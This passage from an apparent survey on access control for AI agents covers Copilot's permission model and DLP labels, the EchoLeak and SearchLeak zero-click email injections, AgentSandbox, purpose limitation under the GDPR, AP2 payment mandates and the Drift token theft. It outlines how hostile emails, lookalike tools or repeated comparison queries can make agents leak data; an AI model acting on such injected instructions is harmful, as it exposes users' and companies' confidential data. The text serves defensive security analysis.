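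The model that writes the policy can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. In MiniScope's tests, models often made errors with Outlook, where the scope Mail.ReadWrite seems to include everything in Mail.Read but does not. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. The rules they wrote by hand with that knowledge stopped every attack.

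Keeping outside text away from the policy writer removes one source of error but not the others. It is safer for the model to propose a policy and for a program to enforce it, within limits that the model cannot change. Progent supports this by letting an organisation write general policies, such as a ban on payments to new recipients, that no policy for a single task can override.

### Counting what remains possible

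A low attack success rate can come from narrow permissions or from a model that happened to resist the attacks in the test. An agent with an unlimited payment token would have a 0% attack success rate if it ignored every malicious instruction in the test, but it could still empty the account later. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that an evaluation should count the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as those that occurred. An attack test only samples the effects that break the condition E ⊆ P from the Gmail example, meaning those that the controls allow but the user never approved.

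For the payment to BillPay, permission for the tool alone gives the agent excess access, because it could also pay any other recipient or any other amount. Fixing the recipient and the amount removes that excess, and the budget prevents a second payment. MiniScope's figures for connectors are a simple version of this measure, counting the 18 surplus Gmail operations available to ChatGPT whether or not anyone had ever misused them.

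Excess authority also has to be measured over time. *CreepScope* (2026) measures authority that stays open after an agent has finished using it, and distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal throughout a task. For example, AC4A's write access to a calendar date is correctly authorised when the agent moves the meeting, but is no longer minimal once the meeting has been moved.

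A system that refused everything would grant no excess permissions, so an evaluation also has to report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users. None of the four systems has a full set of these figures. To count excess permissions, someone must first write down what the user approved for each test task, and the request may not make that clear. ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of whether agents choose tools with more privilege than they need, excludes cases where reviewers found the difference in privilege ambiguous. This makes scoring possible but leaves out some of the requests for which least privilege is hardest to define.

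## Microsoft 365 Copilot and need-to-know

ToolFence, Progent and MiniScope mainly limit what an agent does. For an assistant that mostly answers questions about a company's files, the main risk is what it reads, since it sends no money and deletes nothing. Microsoft 365 Copilot, built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, is such an assistant. It had 15 million paid seats in February 2026, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

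Copilot surfaces only data that the user has at least permission to view, as Microsoft explains. Need-to-know is stricter. Let A be the items a user may open, T the items the task requires, and C the items whose text reaches the model. Copilot's rule is C ⊆ A, while need-to-know requires

C ⊆ A ∩ T.

Most of what an employee is allowed to open has nothing to do with the question they are asking, so permission to open something does not establish a need to know it.

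### How Copilot finds material

When a user types a request, Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the service through which Microsoft's programs reach an organisation's files, mail and other data. It also searches what Microsoft calls a semantic index. It adds the results to the request and sends it to a language model. After the model replies, Copilot consults both sources again before returning the answer.

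The semantic index represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. In Microsoft's example, a user wants the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The user does not have to remember the wording, because the search also covers words with similar meanings, such as "elated" and "amazed". One index covers text files on the organisation's SharePoint sites, which are shared online folders and pages. A personal index covers the user's own mailbox and documents.

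The organisation-wide index includes files that a given user is not permitted to open, but the search returns only files that the user can open. Checking permissions during the search is sound because no prompt can make the model reveal the text of a file it never received.

The range of material Copilot draws on can grow without any decision by the customer. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Copilot would also draw on private communities and events, while existing permissions would still apply. The change was on by default, and customers could not turn it off.

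### Old oversharing becomes visible

In many companies A is larger than anyone intended. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that security experts think the joke describes a real risk, because employees already have permission to see so much. Suppose a manager once saved a list of planned layoffs on a site that all staff can read. The mistake did little harm while nobody knew the list was there, but an employee who asks Copilot about the future of their department may now get a summary of the list.

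Badly shared files had been protected by being hard to find, and Copilot makes them much easier to find, even though Microsoft is right that indexing a file doesn't change anyone's permissions. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering".

If someone creates a link that works for the whole organisation, the file's contents enter only the personal indexes of people who follow it. The link alone does not put the file in the organisation-wide index.

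The obvious remedy is to correct the permissions. Microsoft sells reports that identify overshared sites, and administrators can temporarily restrict Copilot's organisation-wide search to a list of approved sites while the owners of the others fix the access settings. This shrinks A but does not reduce it to T. For example, a personnel manager may rightly have access to every salary in the company but need none of them to write an invitation to the summer party.

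### Labels and exclusions

Several controls let a person open an item while limiting what Copilot does with it. Many depend on sensitivity labels, tags such as "Confidential" that an organisation attaches to files and emails. A label can also encrypt an item and give people separate rights to view the text (VIEW) and to copy it (EXTRACT). The table draws on Microsoft's documentation of these rights, its data loss prevention (DLP) policies and its controls on oversharing.

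| Control | Can the user still open the item? | What Copilot can do for that user |
|---|---|---|
| Label without encryption or a DLP policy | Yes | Summarise the item and show its label |
| Encryption that grants VIEW but not EXTRACT | Yes | Link to the item |
| DLP policy for the item's label | Yes | Cite the item without using its contents |
| Restricted Content Discovery on a site | Yes | Not find the item by searching |
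| Access restricted to a named group | Only group members | Nothing for anyone outside the group |

These controls treat an item the same way whatever the task is. If a DLP policy covers confidential files, Copilot will leave a confidential salary review out of the party invitation, but it will also refuse to summarise the review for the manager whose job is to read it. The controls therefore only approximate need-to-know, and a company has to choose between letting Copilot use confidential files in tasks that don't need them and blocking their use in tasks that do.

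The DLP policy does not cover emails sent before 2025 or calendar invitations, according to Microsoft's April 2026 documentation. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, the policy initially applied only to files in Microsoft's online storage. Microsoft expected to finish extending it to other locations in June 2026, according to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026).

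Group conversations raise a different problem because others besides the person asking can read the answer. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of the other members. It could therefore summarise a file for people who are not allowed to open it. Microsoft warns the person asking of this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off. A stricter agent would use only items that every member of the channel is allowed to open.

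### The confidential-mail fault of 2026

In January 2026, the DLP policy failed to stop Copilot Chat from summarising some customers' emails that had a confidential label. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, customers first reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February. Microsoft expected to complete the repair by 24 February. It blamed a code error, which seems to have affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

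It is unclear how many organisations this involved, since Microsoft had not given a number when TechRepublic published *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*. The National Health Service (NHS) in England posted Microsoft's notice on its support site. TahawulTech reported that the NHS told the BBC that the contents of any affected emails would stay with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed.

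Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see", according to DIGIT. That is probably true, since the folders hold a user's own messages. In the notation above, C ⊆ A still held. But customers had set the policy to keep certain text away from the model even when the user was allowed to read it, and that protection failed. The direct harm was probably small, but if the same error had affected the inbox, Copilot could have mixed other people's confidential messages into new documents.

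Customers could not detect the fault from their settings, which were correct. The Microsoft 365 for IT Pros article reports that its writer ran an affected system and did not notice the fault until a reader left a comment. The writer then sent a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. By then the fix had arrived, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. An administrator could repeat this test in a few minutes after every major update, using one labelled message in each folder.

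### EchoLeak

In the confidential-mail fault, Copilot read text it should not have read. EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability, let outsiders obtain text that Copilot was allowed to read. An attacker could send an email containing instructions for Copilot, and data could leave the company without the recipient opening the email or clicking on anything.

Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, written by the researchers who found the flaw, explains that any data in the model's working text could have leaked, including the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from Microsoft Graph, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. That text did not include files that Copilot could have opened but had not fetched.

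Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft also confirmed that no customers had been affected.

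Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as an example of a wider class of weakness. It had a product to sell against that class, but later discoveries support its view. SearchLeak followed in June 2026 and could expose emails and authentication codes, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes that flaw as fully mitigated. On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more flaws that attackers could exploit through an unread email. Microsoft has patched these too. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

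### Why reading is an exposure

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes such leaks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. An agent can meet the first two conditions just by reading. Each item it retrieves adds to what an attacker could steal, and any item written by an outsider may contain the instruction to steal it.

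Since August 2026, administrators have been able to stop Copilot from retrieving external emails (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). The option is in preview and off by default. It would suit a legal department better than a sales team, whose questions are mostly about customers' emails.

Text can also do harm without an attacker. Suppose an agent negotiates with a supplier after reading a memo that allows it to pay up to 9,000 euros. It might quote the memo or open with an offer of 8,900 euros. An enforcement point could catch the quotation by searching outgoing messages for the memo's wording, but it would have little basis for blocking the offer, which is within the limit and contains nothing secret. The only reliable way to keep the ceiling from influencing the first offer is to keep the memo out of the model's working text until that offer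 is made.

Permission to read something also does not imply permission to share it. In Zhou and Zhang's report-writing example, the agent needs separate permissions to read the records, send them to an outside service, and share the draft with a second agent for review. They add that a stored result can outlast the user's access to its source. If a company removes an employee from a project, a summary in the agent's memory may still contain material the employee is no longer allowed to open.

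### Giving the model less to read

The most direct way to enforce need-to-know is to filter retrieval by task. Copilot's search ranks items by relevance, which is different from need. If someone asks what their manager earns, the payroll file is the most relevant document, even if their work doesn't require it. A task filter has to use a rule about the job, such as "for a complaint, only this customer's orders". Microsoft advises companies to restrict an agent by site, data label or sensitivity, and operation, and to define roles around small tasks such as summarising labelled documents.

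Redaction removes parts of an item before the model sees it. This works well for records with fixed fields, where a program can drop the card number from an order and keep the delivery date. It is less reliable in free text, where a phrase like "the only surgeon in the village" identifies a person without naming them. Copilot's nearest equivalent is a DLP policy, which can recognise a passport or card number in a prompt but blocks the whole prompt rather than removing the number. The policy checks only typed text, not uploaded files.

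A tool can also return an answer in place of the record. To decide whether a lamp is still under guarantee, an agent needs a yes or a no, which a program can work out without showing it the order. But an agent can combine several answers to find a hidden value. If a tool returns whether a salary is above any figure the agent names, the agent can halve the range with each question. For a whole number of euros from 0 to 100,000, it needs at most 17 questions, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. Such a tool therefore needs a limit on the number of questions, like ToolFence's limit on payments.

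*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, a design that separates the agent holding private data from the agent that deals with outsiders. A persistent agent holds the user's profile, which may include card numbers, contact details and dietary needs. When the user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, the system creates a temporary agent that starts with no personal information. A component called the data minimiser passes on only the information it judges necessary for the trip. The temporary agent then searches for flights, and the system checks everything it sends and receives against a fixed set of rules. A filter examines its results before they reach the persistent agent. If a malicious flight listing takes control of the temporary agent, it can leak only the information that agent received, and it loses control when the system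 discards the agent at the end of the task.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design by measuring how well agents completed tasks with and without an attack, and how often attacks succeeded. They report that AgentSandbox stayed highly useful while substantially reducing privacy risks. These tests do not directly measure how much unneeded data an agent shares when nobody is attacking it. For example, an agent could book a hotel and resist every attack, yet give the hotel the user's dietary needs, phone number and home address when the hotel may have needed only one of them. The minimiser also learns its rules from task outcomes, balancing privacy against success, so it could learn to share too much if withholding data often makes tasks fail.

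When Copilot creates a document from labelled items, the document receives the highest-priority label among them and that label's protection. ADEPT applied essentially the same rule to new files in the 1960s. If Copilot cannot apply the label, for example because the destination file is read-only, it does not insert the text. But Copilot does not recognise labels on Teams chats, and messages do not inherit their team's label. A summary of a channel in a confidential team can therefore have no label.

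### Looking before knowing what is relevant

All of these mechanisms except labels require someone or something to decide in advance what the task needs, which is often impossible. For example, an agent investigating why a delivery failed may find the reason in a contract, a chat message or a complaint about a different order.

Even an accurate filter can admit many items that a task doesn't require. Suppose an employee has permission to open 10,000 items and the task requires five. A filter that finds all five and wrongly admits 1 per cent of the others passes about 100 unneeded items. A stricter filter admits fewer, but at some point it also drops one of the five. The model may then write a confident answer with no sign that something is missing.

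An agent can reduce the problem by reading in stages, much as Zhou and Zhang propose for granting permissions. It might first see only titles and dates, then extracts from a few items, and open a full document only if its extract is relevant. Copilot's DLP policy does part of this by citing a labelled item without using its contents, so the user knows the item exists and can open it. With Restricted Content Discovery, Copilot doesn't show the user that the item exists, which protects secrets better but is worse for anyone who needs a complete answer. A title alone can also reveal most of a file's contents, as "Redundancies, Leeds office" would.

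In AgentSandbox, the agent can ask the user to justify a disclosure that the minimiser would otherwise refuse. This is a sensible way to handle unusual needs, but if the minimiser refuses too often, users will face the same stream of prompts that wore down the testers in Anthropic's study.

For most office work, a reasonable compromise is to let an agent search fairly widely while it cannot send anything out, and to pass only selected findings to the step that contacts outsiders. The search may still show the user more than the task required, but a malicious email is far less likely to cause a leak outside the company.

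### When harmless items combine

Need-to-know decisions are normally made one item at a time, but several harmless items can reveal something sensitive together, a problem known as aggregation. For example, a calendar might show that the finance director has met the same law firm four times, an expense claim might show a trip to a competitor's home town, and a shared folder might contain a new subfolder with a code name. An employee who saw all three might guess that a takeover is coming. People seldom assemble such fragments, because it takes time and they have to suspect something first. An assistant can do it while answering an innocent question about the director's availability. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* cites Copilot's ability to combine many sources in one answer as a reason for separate controls.

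Inheriting the highest label does not solve this. *Copilot for Microsoft 365* works through an example with two files. One contains personal details and has the label C3. The other contains medical information under patient numbers, without names, and has the lower label C2. If Copilot combines them, the new document gets C3, the higher of the two, although it now connects named people with their medical information and arguably deserves C4. In general, if s is the true sensitivity of some material, the rule assumes that

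s(X ∪ Y) = max(s(X), s(Y)),

whereas the left side can be larger. The article's solution is an automatic rule that looks for both kinds of data in a document and applies C4 when it finds them together.

Permissions combine in the same way. Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and code may look low-risk in each system and still be able to connect data across all of them. A reviewer who approves each permission separately makes four decisions, but there are 11 possible combinations of two or more systems. With ten systems there are 1,013, too many to review by hand.

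An enforcement point can keep a history of what an agent has read and refuse any item that would complete a forbidden combination. For the two medical files, an agent that had opened the list of names could not open the patient records in the same session. This only covers combinations that somebody has thought to forbid, such as names with diagnoses. It would not have caught the takeover, because nobody would think to forbid combining calendars with expense claims. The history also has to cover the user across sessions and agents. Otherwise the user can request the names and the diagnoses in separate sessions and join the two lists.

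## Purpose limitation in data protection law and in payment mandates

Limiting what an agent can read does not control how it later uses the text. European data protection law restricts later use, but it relies on legal judgements that a program cannot easily make. For purchases, a recent payment protocol turns part of the user's purpose into signed fields that a program can check.

### The rule in the GDPR

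*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, is the European Union's main privacy law. Under Article 5(1)(b), a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes.

A company that wants to use the data for a new purpose has to judge whether that purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider, and Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, notes that the list is not exhaustive. The company can skip this test if the person consents to the new use, or if a law protecting certain public interests, such as crime prevention, allows it.

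Suppose a shop's agent received a customer's address to deliver a parcel, and a month later uses it for marketing.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | The delivery address used for marketing |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak, since the delivery is over |
| Context of collection | The customer gave the address to receive an order |
| Nature of the data | Ordinary, unless the goods reveal something like an illness |
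| Consequences for the person | Unwanted post, and more of it if other companies get the address |
| Safeguards | An easy way to refuse would help; encryption would not, because the mailing needs the address |

The marketing would probably fail this test. Sending a catalogue from the same shop is easier to defend than selling the address to another company, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about the catalogue because Article 6(4) does not assign weights to the factors. An agent that uses the address to replace a lamp broken in transit is still delivering the order.

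Even a compatible use needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract. According to Thomas Helbing, this can be the same basis that supported the original collection.

If the shop had named marketing as a purpose when it collected the address, the later mailing would not be a change of purpose, though the shop would still need a legal basis and the customer could object at any time. The purpose also has to be specific. Thomas Helbing considers labels such as "advertising" and "IT security" too general, and "helping our customers" would be too general to describe what an agent does with their data.

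British law started from the same text but has diverged. *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, lists the conditions under which a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose. If a company originally relied on consent, it usually has to ask for consent again unless that would be unreasonable. For data collected on another basis, the conditions include new consent and research.

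### What regulators wrote about agents in 2026

The ICO's January 2026 report on agents is early thinking, not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. Lewis Silkin's *ICO Tech Futures report agentic AI* (2026) reports that the ICO defines agents partly by their ability to complete open-ended tasks with limited human direction. In Howes Percival's summary of the report, *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*, agents process personal data at a scale that makes purpose limitation harder to apply. In its announcement, *AI'll get that* (2026), the ICO promised to monitor agents throughout the year and to clarify for developers what the law requires.

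Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, followed in February with a longer and more practical document, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national authorities, adopted an opinion on AI models in December 2024, but the opinion does not address the compatibility of purposes.

Open-ended instructions are a problem because the company has to specify its purposes before it processes the data, but the agent chooses its steps later. The AEPD's main example is an agent that notices a trip in an employee's diary, compares hotels, checks exchange rates and the weather, and buys the tickets. The AEPD suggests analysing this as if an office assistant or an outside travel agency had done the work, including how they would have learned of the trip. This comparison is a useful test for vague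 instructions, because an assistant told to "handle my travel" has a reason to look for trips in the diary but not to note who is seeing a doctor.

The comparison does not replace a fresh compliance review, which a company needs when it brings an agent into an established process. The AEPD warns that an agent can change the scope of existing processing and add purposes to it. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) gives the likely reasons for a review, such as an agent's ability to plan sub-tasks, consult memory and call tools. A company that later connects a new tool to the agent should therefore check whether the stated purpose still covers what the agent does.

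Memory can carry data from one purpose to another without anyone opening a file. For example, an agent that books travel may remember that an employee needs a hotel without stairs. If the agent that plans work shifts uses the same memory, information the employee gave about a disability for a booking may affect their hours. The AEPD lists poorly separated memory and excessive retention among the threats. Its countermeasures include separate compartments, strict retention periods and turning memory off. Agents usually "learn" by storing information rather than by retraining the model, so the company can delete what they have learned. With separate memories, however, the employee may have to explain the same need twice.

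When an agent combines tools, it discloses data before it has finished the task. The AEPD describes calls to internet services as "partial outputs". These can contain personal data, but the user and the company may not notice them. A hotel search reveals dates, the booking adds a name, and each service handles the data under its own terms. The company therefore has to consider the purpose at every call. Checking only the finished itinerary would miss any data the agent sent to hotels it did not book.

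### Why a program cannot see a purpose

An agent that wants the address for a delivery and one that wants it for marketing can send exactly the same request, such as "read the address in order 7042". Let q be the information an enforcement point has about a request and f(q) its decision. Then

q(delivery) = q(marketing) implies f(q(delivery)) = f(q(marketing)).

The enforcement point has to allow both requests or refuse both. It can tell them apart reliably only if q includes the purpose and the stated purpose is true. Four methods supply the purpose, and each depends on trusting someone.

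Agrawal and colleagues at IBM proposed Hippocratic databases in 2002. The database stores a list of the purposes for which each kind of data may be used, and every query must include a purpose. A query for "marketing" gets no address if the customer gave it only for delivery. But the database relies on callers to state their purpose truthfully, so a caller that writes "delivery" gets the address even if it intends to use it for marketing.

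Purpose-based access control, which Byun, Bertino and Li developed in 2005, arranges purposes in a tree. "Marketing", for instance, might divide into the shop's own marketing and marketing by third parties. Each piece of data has a set A of allowed purposes and a set P of prohibited ones. A request with the stated purpose a passes only if

a ∈ A↓ and a ∉ P↕.

Here A↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree, and P↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. If a customer allows every purpose except third-party marketing, a request for delivery passes, but a request for "marketing" in general fails because it would include third-party marketing.

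Byun and colleagues also check whether the caller's role entitles it to the purpose it states, so a marketing claim from an agent with only a shipping role is rejected. The company has to trust whoever assigns the roles, and the protection is weak for a general assistant that holds both roles. Giving shipping and marketing to separate agents would let each agent's role limit the purposes it can claim.

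A token can also have a purpose field. The service that issues the token signs it, so the agent can't change "delivery" to "marketing". This moves the trust to the issuer and to every service that accepts the token, since each of those services has to understand and apply the field. Surapani and colleagues found that services have no widely adopted vocabulary for purposes, which is a serious obstacle.

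The fourth method compares the call with a declared task. It either looks up a record, such as an open ticket, or uses rules derived from the request, as ToolFence does. The company has to trust whoever opened the task, and also the model if a model derives the rules. For example, an employee who wants the address for a mailing could open a false delivery ticket.

Even if all four methods work perfectly when the agent reads the address, they can fail to prevent the marketing a month later. One remedy is to keep the address from the agent. The agent could give the courier's tool the order number, and the tool would look up the address and print the label. The agent would have no address to reuse, but the company would have to trust the courier's tool. This works when a single tool can carry out the purpose, as with a delivery, but not when the agent has to reason about the data.

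### How AP2 turns a purchase into fields

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open specification for purchases by agents. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, and standards work continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication. A user expresses a purpose as a mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. PayPal's description of an earlier version lists a Cart Mandate and an Intent Mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces these with a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money.

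Both have an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, and a closed one covers a specific order. If the user is present at the end, they approve the closed mandates directly. If the user has left the agent to shop alone, the process has six steps:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate from the user's request.
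2. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen in a wallet app, shows them to the user. If the user agrees, it signs them. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout with its items and prices.
4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate, which contains a hash of that checkout.
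5. The credential provider, typically the user's wallet, checks the Payment Mandates and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandates and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks the Payment Mandates, and both return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. Ordinary code must make all the checks, and the trusted surface (the confirmation screen) must not use a language model to communicate. The protocol still depends on the operator of that screen being honest. In one of the two trust models, the company that provides the agent also runs the screen and signs with its own key, so a merchant has to trust that company to have obtained the user's consent.

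The limits are divided between the two mandates, as AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* set out.

| Limit | Field in the open mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Allowed merchants | Merchant |
| Item | Acceptable item numbers and a quantity | Merchant |
| Recipient of the money | Allowed payees | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Amount | Currency, maximum and optional minimum | Credential provider, card network, payment processor |
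| Time | Expiry time of each mandate | Whoever verifies that mandate |

The Payment Mandate can also limit the payment date and, for repeated purchases, the number of payments and their total. The merchant checks that the mandates are genuine, that the hash matches the checkout it signed, and that the order meets every limit in the open Checkout Mandate. The checkout limits do not include a maximum price, a product category or a description in words.

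This division applies need-to-know to the merchant. The agent must show each party only the parts of a mandate that party needs, so a merchant that sees only the Checkout Mandate does not learn the most the user would pay. A merchant that acts as its own payment processor, which AP2 permits, does learn this maximum, because the processor checks it. The agent also knows the maximum and could reveal it while shopping.

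### A mandate for running shoes

A user asks an agent to buy running shoes for less than 120 euros within the next 24 hours. The agent finds three suitable models at one shop and drafts the mandates. The open Checkout Mandate names the shop, lists the three item numbers in the user's size, and sets the quantity to one. The open Payment Mandate names the shop as the payee and sets a maximum of 11,999 cents, because AP2 accepts amounts up to and including the maximum. It also contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which ties the payment to this purchase. Both mandates expire 24 hours after the user signs them.

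Let i be the item, n the quantity, m the merchant, p the total in cents, and t the time in seconds since signing. If L is the list of three item numbers, a purchase meets the mandates only if

i ∈ L, n = 1, m = the named shop, p ≤ 11,999 and t ≤ 86,400.

The table assumes that the agent tries each purchase at the named shop within the 24 hours, and that the pairs of shoes are on the list.

| Purchase | Merchant's check | Payment check | Result |
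|---|---|---|---|
| 115-euro pair | Passes | Passes | The agent buys the shoes |
| 130-euro pair | Would pass | Fails on the amount | The credential provider refuses to release a payment token |
| 115-euro gift card | Fails on the item | Passes | The merchant refuses the order |

The purchase of the 115-euro pair could still fail because of small details. Delivery at 6 euros would bring the total to 121 euros, and the payment check would fail. If a new colour has its own item number, the merchant has to refuse it, even if the user would have been delighted with it. The merchant also has to refuse a basket that contains the shoes and an unlisted pair of socks.

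The merchant's check does not block the 130-euro pair because the Checkout Mandate has no price limit. The credential provider stops the purchase before the merchant receives a payment token. The agent could then ask the user to approve this pair, and the user's direct approval would replace the old limit.

The gift card is the most dangerous of the three, since anyone who obtains its code can spend it. The credential provider sees an allowed payee and an acceptable amount, so it releases the token. Only the merchant can tell that the item is wrong, but it would earn money from the sale. A merchant that skips the check would complete the order. The signed documents would show that the user authorised shoes and the merchant sold a gift card, which should help the user in a dispute but would not stop the sale.

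The result also depends on whether the agent included the list of items. Limits are optional in AP2, so a mandate with only a shop, an amount and a deadline would permit the gift card. A merchant must reject a limit it doesn't recognise, in line with fail-safe defaults, but a missing limit allows everything it would have ruled out. The user therefore has to notice on the confirmation screen that the list is missing.

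The agent could also buy the shoes twice. Suppose the user had allowed two shops, each selling one of the models. The maximum applies to each payment, so two orders at 115 euros would both pass the check and cost 230 euros in total. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt, and relies on ordinary code in the agent to enforce this. Credential providers, card networks and processors may refuse overlapping orders, but the specification does not require them to. ToolFence's budget of one payment is stricter.

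The documentation could also mislead programmers about units. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50 for a limit in dollars. If the agent writes 119.99 and the credential provider reads it as cents, the provider will refuse every shoe purchase. If the agent writes 11,999 and the provider reads it as euros, the limit will be a hundred times too high.

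### What a mandate leaves open

A mandate can contain only the parts of a user's intent that someone has translated into fields. The user may have wanted comfortable shoes for a first marathon, but the mandate contains three item numbers. If the agent chose badly, or a malicious review led it to pick a poor pair, the order can still pass every check. AP2's documentation acknowledges this and claims only that the limits cap the damage. Here the user could lose up to 119.99 euros on unsuitable shoes if the agent buys only once.

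The documentation gives the example of a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. A field can hold the price limit but not the meaning of "near". The agent has to repeat its understanding of the request to the user before it shops alone. A merchant that is unsure can also require the user to return and confirm, but both steps depend on someone noticing the ambiguity.

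The list of items also has to exist before the user leaves. An agent looking for any good offer over the next 24 hours does not know all the item numbers in advance. It can list hundreds of shoes, which the user is unlikely to read, or omit the list, in which case the mandate also permits gift cards. AP2 lets others define new kinds of limit, so someone could add a "running shoes" category. Merchants would then decide which products belong in it, and the user would have to trust them.

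EMVCo, the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for payments by agents. Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange details of what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), and the framework would give them access to this information. If an issuer knew that a user had authorised an agent to buy shoes, and also knew what was in the basket, it could question the purchase of a gift card. However, the issuer would also learn more about what its customers buy.

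A mandate restricts the agent's purpose but not the merchant's. To deliver the shoes, the shop needs a name and an address. It also learns the customer's size and can infer that they probably run. AP2 limits what the agent discloses during the purchase and leaves any later sharing to agreements outside the protocol. The company that provides the agent may learn more than the shop, including which shoes the user considered and the most they would pay. To use this information for a new purpose, such as advertising a running club, either company has to apply the same Article 6(4) test as the shop that wanted to send marketing to a delivery address.

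## The stolen Drift tokens and temporary access

The mandate for running shoes expires after 24 hours, but many agents have standing access, which lasts until somebody withdraws it. One was Drift, an AI chat agent made by the software company Salesloft to answer visitors on companies' websites. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers, sales and complaints. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records.

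The case matters for agents because Drift's tokens worked for anyone who had a copy, whether or not Drift was talking to a visitor. The human thieves did not trick Drift's model, and the agent did not misbehave.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' data

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the thieves had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how they got in or why it kept the tokens there.

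*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, says the thefts from Salesforce accounts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves exported large volumes of data, including support cases and user details, and searched it for passwords and cloud keys. On 9 August they also used tokens for another product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

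Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions possible unauthorised access to the data of "a small number of customers". Google's figure may include organisations whose tokens the thieves took but never used, so it is best read as an upper estimate of the data thefts known at the time.

On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

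Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, published a timeline of its case. The thieves entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days finding out what it contained. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in a single bulk job that took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. In the stolen text it found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers could have pasted into support requests. Revoking Drift's access did not disable these tokens, so Cloudflare had to replace each one.

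### Access tokens, refresh tokens and revocation

Under OAuth, an app often holds two tokens for an account. It sends the access token with every request for data. It sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which issues a new access token without asking the user to log in again. The access token can therefore expire within minutes while the connection lasts for months.

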